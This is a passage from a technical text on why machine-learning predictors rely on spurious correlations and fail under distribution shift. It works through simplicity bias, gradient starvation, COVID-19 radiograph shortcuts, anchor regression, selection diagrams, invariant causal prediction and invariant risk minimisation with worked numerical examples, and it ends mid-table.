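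They found the same thing with images of a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

A theorem by Shah and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer suggests why training favours simple features. In their setup, one feature separates the classes at a single threshold, and another has three bands, with one class at 0 and the other at −1 and 1. The banded feature has no overall upward or downward trend with the label, so early updates to its weights mostly cancel out, while updates for the single-threshold feature all push in the same direction. By the time the network classifies almost everything correctly, its weights on the banded feature have hardly moved from their starting values.

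Simplicity bias can reduce accuracy on data from the training distribution, although people often credit it with helping networks generalise. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, while every complex feature could still predict all of them. The networks kept using only the simple feature and scored about 95%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not fix this.

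The argument is weakest when it extends results from these datasets to real ones. Shah and colleagues hypothesize, but do not show, that real spurious features are the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". They define the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

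In **gradient starvation**, learning one good feature weakens the training signal for the others. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an example's gradient is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives to the correct label. With two classes, p starts at about 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised p to 0.99, the gradient is fifty times smaller for every feature in that example, including those the network has not learned yet.

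*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in an idealised setting where a very wide network behaves like a linear function of its parameters.

Its evidence from real photographs comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network classified 94.6% of test images correctly, but only 40.4% of those of blond men, its worst group. A penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the gradient vanishes, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy to 91.6%. This fits the starvation account, though the CelebA version of the penalty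 had four settings to tune.

The paper's other main experiment, Coloured MNIST, is harder to interpret. The task is to predict whether a handwritten digit is below five, and the digit's colour agrees with the label in most training images but in only 10% of test images. ERM scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test. But a quarter of the labels were also flipped at random, so shape can predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicts 85% of the pooled training labels. Using colour therefore directly lowers the training loss, just as using X2 does in the regression.

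A follow-up check is more informative about starvation. On blank images that kept only the reversed colour, the ERM network and the penalised network both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. With the digits restored, the ERM network scored 23.9% and the penalised network 67.2%. The penalty had not removed the shortcut, but it had let the network learn the shape as well. Starvation can also help, since a network that never learns the weaker features cannot overfit to them.

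**Geometric and statistical skews** can produce the same failure under much weaker assumptions. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out that earlier explanations assume a hard task, where the causal feature is either noisy or more complicated than the spurious one. In the tasks they study, a linear predictor could classify every example by shape alone, and the background agrees with the label only most of the time, yet linear predictors still use the background.

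The geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. Given enough time, gradient descent on such data tends towards the *maximum-margin* predictor, which has the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly with a score of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on standard image datasets that fitting more examples takes larger weights. A predictor that uses only shape needs weights on shape large enough to fit all the examples. A predictor that also uses the background can classify most of the cows on grass and camels on sand with one extra weight, and needs shape mainly for the few exceptions. Its weights are smaller overall, so the maximum-margin predictor uses the background as well as shape.

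Their theorem bounds the background's weight. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to fit everything by shape. If the background takes the values +1 and −1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. With r = 1/16, the weight is at least 0.5, so reversing the background removes the whole margin of an example that scored 1. As r approaches 1, the weight must go to zero.

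The statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. Suppose the background agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first step changes the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p = 0.9. Later steps can undo this, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls. The background's relative contribution decays only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving what remains after a thousand steps would take about a million steps in total.

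To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, with a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one and disagreed in the other. They duplicated the first kind until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Exact duplicates don't change the maximum-margin predictor, but the networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature. In a separate test, they added a coloured line to small photographs and made its colour correlate with the class only in training. The network's accuracy fell by more than 10 points when the correlation was removed.

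The paper also shows that, for linear predictors on these easy tasks, the failure disappears when both skews are removed. It does not make this claim for deep networks on real data, where other causes are expected too.

### Larger networks and small groups

A bigger network can do worse on groups where a spurious correlation fails, even if it has room for both the spurious feature and the causal one. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of network size on CelebA in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They gave examples in small groups more weight, so that blond men counted as much in the loss as each of the other groups. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Widening the network lowered the average error but raised the worst-group error above 60%, even though the large networks fitted every training example.

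Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose there are 3,000 examples, the spurious feature is wrong for 300 of them, and the causal feature is noisy enough to mislead in 480. A network large enough to memorise can reach zero training error using either feature, but using the spurious one leaves fewer examples to memorise. A small network cannot memorise the 300 exceptions, and because they carry so much weight in the loss, it has to learn a feature that works for them. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, but only when the exceptions make up no more than about one example in 2,000.

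This result, that larger models rely more on shortcuts, applies only to training that gives the small groups extra weight. Under plain ERM, the worst-group error was high at every model size. Extra weight stops mattering once a model fits all the training data, because the maximum-margin predictor is the same with or without it. Discarding data worked much better. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error about as low as that of the small network trained on the full dataset.

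### What later work adds

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* also notes that Sagawa and colleagues' result concerns reweighted training, and develops the theory for empirical risk minimisation (ERM) instead. It analyses regularisation, simplicity and model size together, first in linear regression and then in over-parameterised non-linear models. This supports the idea that easily learned features matter, but it also confirms that some reliance on spurious features improves prediction on the training distribution. Removing that reliance may therefore worsen performance on an ordinary test set.

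The evidence on large pretrained models is less direct. The four accounts above rest on linear models and fairly small image networks, and none of their experiments used a large language model. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), still describes machine learning models in general as sensitive to spurious correlations.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether one implies or contradicts the other. Popular datasets let models get the right answer from only one of the two sentences. Researchers found the problem by building special test sets, and the paper argues that standard evaluations often miss such shortcuts. But it is a position paper, and most of the experiments it cites on this task are from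 2018 to 2022, so it is weak evidence about how often current models rely on them.

Pretraining on varied data could weaken a shortcut that exists in only one source. The argument from the two-feature regression still applies, because a language model's pretraining also minimises average prediction loss on recorded data. It is still an open question how much simplicity bias, gradient starvation and the skews add to this effect in large models.

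### COVID-19 in chest radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. They built two datasets from four public collections:

| | Negative radiographs | Positive radiographs |
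|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from one hospital in the United States | 408 from figures in publications and from websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

Dataset I copies the design of the published work. Every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly. A network could reach zero loss without using the part of the image that shows the lungs. Methods that make a network ignore the source don't help here, because the network would also have to ignore the disease.

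The networks did very well on new images from Dataset I but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. DeGrave and colleagues had expected Dataset II to be a safer training set because its images came from one region, but networks trained on it also did well on new images from it and badly on Dataset I. Simpler models had the same problem. Performance also dropped when the positive test images were limited to those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs are unlikely to explain the drop. Pretraining the main network on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, did not prevent the failure.

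*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison. A network trained on COVIDx, a popular public dataset, had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside datasets. A network trained on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and months had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on outside datasets. Choosing between the two by internal score would have favoured the first network, which performed worse on outside data.

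Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on only normal radiographs to detect only differences in sharpness or contrast. On COVIDx, these networks separated positive from negative images with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81, although their training data contained no COVID-19 images. Erasing visible marks from the images would not remove this kind of shortcut.

To find out which features their networks used, DeGrave and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows left over from published figures, the edges of the image, and the outline of the heart.

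Such maps only suggest which features matter, so the researchers also edited the images. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative radiograph. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by about a million and divided them by almost 300 in the positive one, far larger changes than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds. These edits intervene on the image, and editing a marker cannot change whether the patient is infected. Because the effect sizes come from single examples, they show that the networks used these features but not how much they relied on them on average.

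Testing in another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Side markers differ between hospitals, but other clues can work in both. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or back to front, in images from hospitals they had not trained on. If more men than women test positive in both places, a network that recognises men will keep some of its accuracy in the new hospital without detecting any disease. A network that recognises the direction of the X-rays would do the same if both hospitals X-rayed their sickest patients in bed.

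The researchers infer that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19, because half of it did not transfer and shortcuts probably account for some of the rest, though they did not measure how much. A stable shortcut may still give accurate predictions, but a doctor who already knows the patient's sex and whether the patient can stand learns little from a network that detects the same things in the radiograph.

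## When a changed environment breaks a predictor

COVID-19 affects the lungs in the same way in every hospital, but hospitals mark their radiographs differently, so a network that relies on the markers can fail in a new hospital. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution a predictor was trained on and the one it is used on. We can treat a move to a new environment as an intervention, usually a soft one, on some of the mechanisms. A predictor keeps working if the conditional distribution of the target given the predictor's features does not depend on the mechanisms that changed.

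*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) considers a feature and a target, one of which causes the other, when no hidden variable influences both. It assumes that the mechanism by which the cause produces the effect is independent of the distribution of the cause, so a change in that distribution gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change. For example, two species with different genomes may splice genetic messages with much the same machinery. This independence holds only in the causal direction. P(effect) and P(cause | effect) both depend on the distribution of the cause and on the mechanism, so they usually change together.

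### What changes and what stays fixed

The table adds hidden common causes and selection to the cases with a single arrow.

| What changes | Graph | P(X) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cause of Y | X → Y | changes | can change | can change | fixed |
| The mechanism of Y | X → Y | fixed | can change | can change | changes |
| The frequency of Y | Y → X | can change | changes | fixed | can change |
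| The mechanism from Y to its effect | Y → X | can change | fixed | changes | can change |
| A hidden common cause | X ← U → Y | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Selection that depends on both X and Y | any | can change | can change | can change | can change |

The mildest case is a change in the distribution of Y's causes, X, because P(Y | X) stays the same. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. A predictor can still fail if it learned P(Y | X) badly where training data were scarce. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that training on finite data may favour a simple function that fits well only where the training inputs were common. For example, a straight line fitted to light rain may predict the depth of water badly in a downpour that overwhelms the drains, even though the drains work as they always did.

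A predictor of Y from X can break when the frequency of Y changes. Suppose 80% of influenza patients and 5% of other patients have a fever. If 20% of a clinic's patients have influenza in winter, a patient with a fever has it with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.80. If only 1% have it in summer, the probability is about 0.14. Influenza is still as likely to cause a fever, so P(X | Y), the probability of fever given influenza status, is unchanged, and anyone who knows the new frequency of influenza can correct the predictor with Bayes' rule.

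**The mechanism from Y to its effects** can change. Suppose it is winter again, but most influenza patients take a fever-reducing drug before they arrive, so only 20% of all influenza patients have a fever. The probability of influenza given a fever drops from 0.80 to 0.50, and the probability given no fever rises from 0.05 to about 0.17. Adjusting the predictor for a new base rate would not correct this, because the base rate has not changed.

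If a clinic suddenly records more fevers, there may be more influenza, or the thermometers may be reading too high. A fever is stronger evidence of influenza in the first case and weaker evidence in the second. The two cases can be hard to tell apart without labels showing which patients have influenza. Schölkopf and colleagues can separate them from unlabelled data only with extra assumptions, such as one about the shape of the noise.

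**A hidden common cause.** The umbrella example had rain 30% of the time. In a town where it rains 5% of the time and people have the same habits, every observed distribution is different:

| | 30% rain | 5% rain |
|---|---|---|
| P(umbrella) | 0.31 | 0.135 |
| P(wet) | 0.355 | 0.14 |
| P(umbrella given wet) | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| P(wet given umbrella) | 0.76 | 0.35 |

Given the weather, umbrellas and wet streets have the same joint distribution in both towns, but this doesn't help a predictor without weather data. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) simulates a more extreme case, an example of Simpson's paradox with environments in place of stone sizes. Y increases with X within every environment, but the mean of a hidden common cause differs between environments, and a regression on the pooled data has a negative slope.

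Selection into a dataset leaves P(Y | X) the same as in the population if the chance of being selected depends only on X, and leaves P(X | Y) the same if it depends only on Y. If the chance depends on both, either distribution may differ from the population's.

Selection can also change how a measured common cause relates to the target. *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) splits the covariance between a feature and the target into one part per causal path. Suppose a symptom depends on the severity of a disease with coefficient 0.4 and on age with coefficient 0.5, with every variable scaled to variance 1. If age and severity are correlated at 0.6 in the training data, the covariance between symptom and severity is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. In a hospital whose admissions leave age and severity uncorrelated, the covariance is 0.4.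 Chaibub Neto corrects for this by subtracting the estimated contribution of age from the symptom. This has to be done for new patients as well as in the training data, because their symptoms also contain the contribution of age.

### When the change is large enough to matter

Dropping a feature improves predictions in a new environment when the predictor gives the feature weight, the shift changes the feature's relationship to the target, and the resulting harm exceeds the benefit the feature used to provide. We can calculate when this happens in the regression of water depth Y on rainfall X1 and a depth sensor X2. ERM gave rainfall and the sensor a weight of 1/2 each, with a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for rainfall alone.

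The predictor's error on a single case is (N1 − N2)/2, where N1 is the noise in the depth and N2 the noise in the sensor. Rainfall cancels out, so a wetter climate doesn't change the accuracy. Changes to the sensor do:

| Change to the sensor | Mean squared error with both features | Rainfall alone is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Its noise variance becomes t | (1 + t)/4 | t > 3 |
| Every reading moves by b | 0.5 + b²/4 | b is beyond ±1.41 |
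| It reads k × Y plus the usual noise | (k² − 3k + 3)/2 | k < 0.38 or k > 2.62 |
| It is stuck at a constant c | 1.25 + c²/4 | always |

So the noise variance can triple before the sensor does any net harm. The sensor is still informative at t = 3, since a predictor refitted in the new environment would give it a weight of 1/4 and have an error of 0.75. The harm comes from keeping the old weight when the sensor has become less reliable.

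A stuck sensor is different because its reading no longer carries any information. The predictor still gives rainfall only half the weight it needs, so its error is at least 1.25 even when c equals the average reading from training.

Using only the causes of Y does not protect a predictor against a change in the mechanism of Y. If the variance of N1 becomes s, the error is s with rainfall alone and (1 + s)/4 with both features, so rainfall alone is better only if s is below 1/3. The sensor becomes more valuable as depth becomes harder to predict from rainfall.

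### The lowest worst-case error

Anyone who knows how the sensor might change can use the thresholds above. Without that knowledge, a natural question is which predictor has the lowest worst-case error.

Suppose an adversary can set rainfall and the sensor reading to any values but cannot change how rainfall produces depth. If a linear predictor gives the sensor weight w2, fixing the sensor at c adds w2²c² to its mean squared error. The adversary can make c as large as it likes, so the worst-case error is infinite unless w2 = 0. If w2 = 0 and rainfall has weight w1, fixing rainfall at a adds (1 − w1)²a², which is also unbounded unless w1 = 1. Only the predictor that uses the cause, rainfall, alone and with its true coefficient of 1 therefore has a finite worst-case error, and its error is 1 under every intervention.

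This robustness has been known since Trygve Haavelmo's work in 1943, according to *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021). *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general version. If the distribution of Y given a set of features is the same in every environment, then predicting Y by its mean given those features minimises the worst-case squared error over all environments that share this conditional distribution. The causal parents of Y form such a set if the data include all of them and the mechanism of Y does not change.

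Both conditions are demanding. Researchers can check whether a conditional distribution is the same across their training environments, but not whether it stays the same in an environment they have not seen. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this and believe that any nontrivial claim about unseen environments requires such an assumption.

Their result about average error is also useful, since the worst case may be irrelevant to someone who expects moderate changes. They study a feature equal to γY plus noise, where γ varies at random between environments, like the factor k in the sensor table. If γ averages zero, a regression that pools the training data and uses every feature has a higher average error on new environments than one that uses only the invariant set. If the average is not zero, the pooled regression has the higher average error only if γ varies enough.

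### When a cause is missing

If a causal parent is hidden, as the roofs were in the earlier example of two towns, a predictor that uses the remaining parents can fail even though the mechanism of Y has not changed. The distribution of Y given the observed parents is an average over the hidden ones, weighted by how common each hidden value is, so it changes when those weights change.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse a system with a hidden parent C1, an observed parent C2, and a third variable X that does not affect Y:

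Y = C1 + C2 + noise

X = C1 − C2 + noise

C1, C2 and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. The best prediction from C2 alone is C2 + μ, where μ is the mean of C1, so it depends on something the predictor cannot see. X is a *proxy* for C1, as a laboratory measurement may be for a patient's underlying condition. If we fit both predictors in an environment with μ = 0, the one with the proxy gives weights of 3/2 to C2 and 1/2 to X. Their mean squared errors are then:

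| Environment | C2 only | C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C1 rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise variance of X rises from 1 to 9 | 2 | 3.5 |

The causal predictor does much worse than the predictor that uses the proxy when the hidden parent shifts, but better when the proxy becomes very noisy. If nothing else changes, it does better once the proxy's noise variance exceeds 3, which is the same as the earlier threshold only by coincidence. A rise in the mean of C1 raises this threshold, because the proxy then compensates for part of a larger error.

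Zuo and Wang suggest looking at unlabelled data from the new environment before deciding whether to use X. Extra noise in X increases its variance relative to that of C2, while a shift in the mean of C1 does not. But they show that no summary of the unlabelled data is enough to decide if a shift in the hidden parent and a shift in the proxy look the same in the observed features. Reddy and colleagues also use hidden common causes to explain why predictors with every available feature did well in a study of 16 real datasets.

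### Anchor regression for limited shifts

Ordinary least squares does best on the training distribution, while the causal coefficients do best when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a compromise for shifts of limited size. The method requires an *anchor*, a variable that nothing else in the system influences and that accounts for some of the variation in the training data. The anchor might be the season, the hospital or the experimental batch.

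The method splits each prediction error into the part that a linear regression on the anchor can predict and the remainder. It then chooses the coefficients that minimise

mean square of the remainder + γ × mean square of the part predicted by the anchor

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises errors that vary with the anchor, such as predicting too high in winter and too low in summer.

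In their worked example, the anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden common cause, and

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but ordinary least squares gives about 1.67. X really is a cause of Y here, and the extra 0.67 comes from its correlation with H. So a predictor can rely on a spurious correlation even if its only feature is a causal parent. For this system the anchor regression coefficient works out to (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), or about 1.29 at γ = 5.

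Now suppose that in a new environment a constant shift replaces A in the equation for X. The mean squared errors are:

| Shift in X | Least squares (1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (1.29) | Causal coefficient (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

The causal predictor's error is the same at every shift, but the predictor beats least squares only when the shift exceeds 2, and anchor regression only when the shift exceeds about 3.5.

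Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear systems, the penalised loss equals the worst-case mean squared error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, up to √γ times as large. In the example, γ = 5 covers any shift in X up to √5 ≈ 2.24. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) also notes that ordinary least squares has the same kind of guarantee for shifts up to 1. As γ grows without limit, the coefficient approaches the *instrumental-variables* estimate, which uses only the variation in X that the anchor produced. Here that is the causal coefficient, because A affects Y only through X. If A also affects Y or H directly, the method no longer recovers the causal coefficient, but the prediction guarantee still holds.

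The guarantee doesn't cover shifts in other directions. The anchor in the example never moved H, so no choice of γ gives a guarantee against a shift in H. The causal coefficient gives no protection either. If the mean of H moves by h and X receives no other shift, the causal predictor's error is 5 + 4h², which is larger for every h than the least squares error of about 3.22 + 1.78h². Users of anchor regression therefore need to know roughly how large future shifts will be and whether the anchor has already produced similar ones.

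### Selection diagrams

If researchers know which mechanisms may differ but not by how much, they can use the causal graph to test whether a result will transfer. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) adds a square node S to the graph for each mechanism that may differ between two populations, with an arrow to the variable that mechanism produces. The resulting graph is called a *selection diagram*. A variable without such an arrow is assumed to have the same mechanism in both populations. A result is *transportable* if the diagram and the available data determine its value in the new population.

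Suppose a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment for each age group, and New York's population is older. If only the age distribution differs, the effect in New York is the average of the age-specific effects, weighted by New York's ages:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here z is age and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and that proficiency depends on age but has no effect on treatment or outcome. If proficiency differs because New Yorkers learn languages younger, and the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies without reweighting. If it differs because New Yorkers are older, reweighting may be necessary. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so we can tell which formula is right only from the position of the S node.

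For a predictor, the test is whether its features block every path between S and the target. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, illustrate this with a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin because of the risk of heart disease. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so S points to aspirin:

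S → aspirin ← smoking → cancer

Aspirin is a collider on this path, so using it as a feature connects S to cancer. Using chest pain also connects them, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin. No choice of features passes the test, so feature selection leaves only the overall frequency of cancer as a prediction.

Subbaswamy and colleagues' alternative, *graph surgery*, predicts from an interventional distribution instead. It deletes the factor for prescribing, as in the truncated factorisation, and keeps the stable ones:

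P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Suppose 10% of patients have cancer, and that among patients on aspirin, chest pain occurs in 40% of those with cancer and 5% of those without. For a patient on aspirin who has chest pain, graph surgery predicts a 47% chance of cancer. If cancer patients in the training hospital are three times as likely as others to take aspirin, an ordinary predictor gives 73%. The 73% estimate is correct in the training hospital, but 47% is correct in a hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking.

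In simulations of this system, ordinary least squares was the most accurate method near the training environments, but its error grew quickly as prescribing habits moved further from those in training. Graph surgery remained stable and was more accurate than predicting from the frequency of cancer alone. It also worked when the target's mechanism varied, a case in which no set of features is stable.

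All of this depends on the diagram being right. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that placing the S nodes takes more knowledge than drawing the causal graph, and if every variable has an S node, no trial result can transfer. A selection diagram also doesn't show how large a change is. A slightly noisier depth sensor and a broken one have the same diagram, although the ordinary predictor should keep using only the noisier one.

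Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared the methods on real data on hourly bicycle rentals. For each of two years, they trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth, using their own proposed causal diagram. Graph surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests, but in two others its error was more than 10% higher than that of least squares. Anchor regression always did at least as well as least squares, but reduced the error by at most 3%.

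## Using several environments to find stable relationships

Selection diagrams and graph surgery require knowing in advance which mechanisms may change. Data from several environments can supply part of that knowledge, because a relationship that stays the same while other things change may well be the mechanism that produces the target.

The equations behind the example of rainfall X1, water depth Y and a depth sensor X2 show how. Arjovsky and colleagues, who wrote them for abstract variables, let the variance of X1 and of the noise in Y, both equal to σ², differ between two environments. Least squares then gives these coefficients:

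| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Rainfall and sensor | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on rainfall alone has the same coefficient in both columns. Someone who had just the first column would have no reason to prefer the causal regression, which has the largest error of the three. Pooling and shuffling the data, as most machine learning does, also throws away the information needed to compare environments.

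### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into an algorithm. It needs measurements of the target and some features in at least two environments, but the user doesn't need to know how the environments differ.

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether the target depends on that subset in the same way in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
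2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report the features that belong to every subset kept.

A fast version of the test fits one regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

Suppose that in the first environment rainfall and both noise terms have variance 1. With plenty of data, the results for three possible second environments are:

| Subset | Rainfall variance is 4 | Sensor noise variance is 4 | Both are 4 |
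|---|---|---|---|
| No features | fails | passes | fails |
| Rainfall | passes | passes | passes |
| Sensor | fails | fails | fails |
| Rainfall and sensor | passes | fails | fails |
| Features reported | rainfall | none | rainfall |

A noisier sensor doesn't change the water, so Y has the same distribution in both environments and the empty subset passes the test. The intersection is then empty, even though the test correctly rejected every subset that contains the sensor. The algorithm can find a cause of Y only if the distribution of Y differs between environments.

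If the test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every reported feature is a causal parent of Y. This is because the set of true parents passes the test with probability at least 1 − α, and when it passes, the intersection of all passing subsets can't contain any other feature. The guarantee requires that no environment changes the mechanism of Y and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable influences Y. It does not require faithfulness.

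An empty answer always satisfies this guarantee, and the algorithm often returns one. With a single environment, the empty subset passes because there is nothing to compare. With similar environments or little data, the test may be too weak to reject it. If two features can substitute for each other and each passes without the other, the intersection contains neither. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that unlimited data would identify, but merging environments to get larger samples can shrink it.

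In a gene-knockout example from Peters and colleagues, the activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more in the knockout data than in ordinary observations, so the empty subset fails the invariance test. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant. The algorithm will still report YPL273W only if every subset that passes includes it.

### Invariant risk minimisation

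Thirty features already have more than a billion subsets, and a photograph has thousands of pixels, none of which is a sensible candidate for a cause. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, therefore learns its own features. It looks for a representation Φ, a function of the raw input, such that the same final predictor w is the best one to put on top of Φ in every training environment. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

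minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: in every training environment e, no other final predictor has a lower loss on top of Φ than w

The constraint is itself an optimisation problem for each environment, which makes the objective very hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and fixes w at the number 1:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) in w, at w = 1)²] over Φ

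If multiplying every prediction by 1.1 or 0.9 would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero, so the penalty is positive. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

With squared error, the slope is zero when the average of (prediction − Y) × prediction is zero. For a predictor w1·X1 + w2·X2 of the water depth, that average is

σ² × [(w1 + w2)(w1 + w2 − 1) + w2(w2 − 1)] + w2²

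In one environment, many pairs of weights make this expression zero, including the least squares weights. If σ² differs between two environments, the expression is zero in both only when the bracket and w2² are zero. Then w2 = 0 and w1 is either 0 or 1, and w1 = 1 has the lower loss. So two environments are enough here to find the causal predictor, which also has the lowest worst-case error. Invariant causal prediction would reject every subset, because the noise in Y differs between the environments.

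A related method, *risk extrapolation*, penalises differences in average loss between environments, as described in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020). In this example, the causal predictor's loss is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Using the sensor alone with a weight of 1 gives a loss of 1 in both, so a strong penalty would select the sensor. If only the sensor's noise changed between environments, the causal predictor's loss would be constant and the penalty would select the causal predictor instead.

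*Group-robust training* minimises the loss in the worst environment or group and doesn't require any relationship to stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this kind of training amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments. It can protect against mixtures of the training environments, but in this example it would fit the σ² = 20 environment and still give the sensor a weight of 0.95.

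### Coloured MNIST

The best-known evidence for IRM is the original version of Coloured MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limits any predictor based on shape to 75% accuracy. They then coloured each digit red or green according to the resulting label, so colour is an effect of the label. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

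| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images (colour-blind oracle) | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

These are averages over ten runs. IRM's accuracy came within about six points of that of a network given no colour information, although IRM's training data did not label colour as the unstable feature.

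The comparison favored IRM, however. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the IRM settings came from a random search for the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. When they ran both methods with random settings and squared error, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss. But when they chose the IRM network by its training objective, it did notably worse in the test environment than a network that always outputs zero. A user with no data from the new environment would have to choose in a similar way, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled method for choosing λ.

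### More unstable features than environments

Coloured MNIST has one unstable feature and two training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues study what happens with more unstable features. In their model, the label causes some features whose distribution is the same in every environment and d others whose averages differ between environments. The predictor receives only a mixture of these features.

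With a linear mixture and E training environments, the solution to the IRM objective provably uses only the stable features when E > d, except in degenerate cases. When E ≤ d and the unstable features' averages are linearly independent across environments, the solution also uses unstable features, because doing so satisfies the constraint and gives a lower loss.

A small example shows why. Suppose two properties of the background, A and B, each have noise of variance 1:

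| | Average of A | Average of B | Average of A + B |
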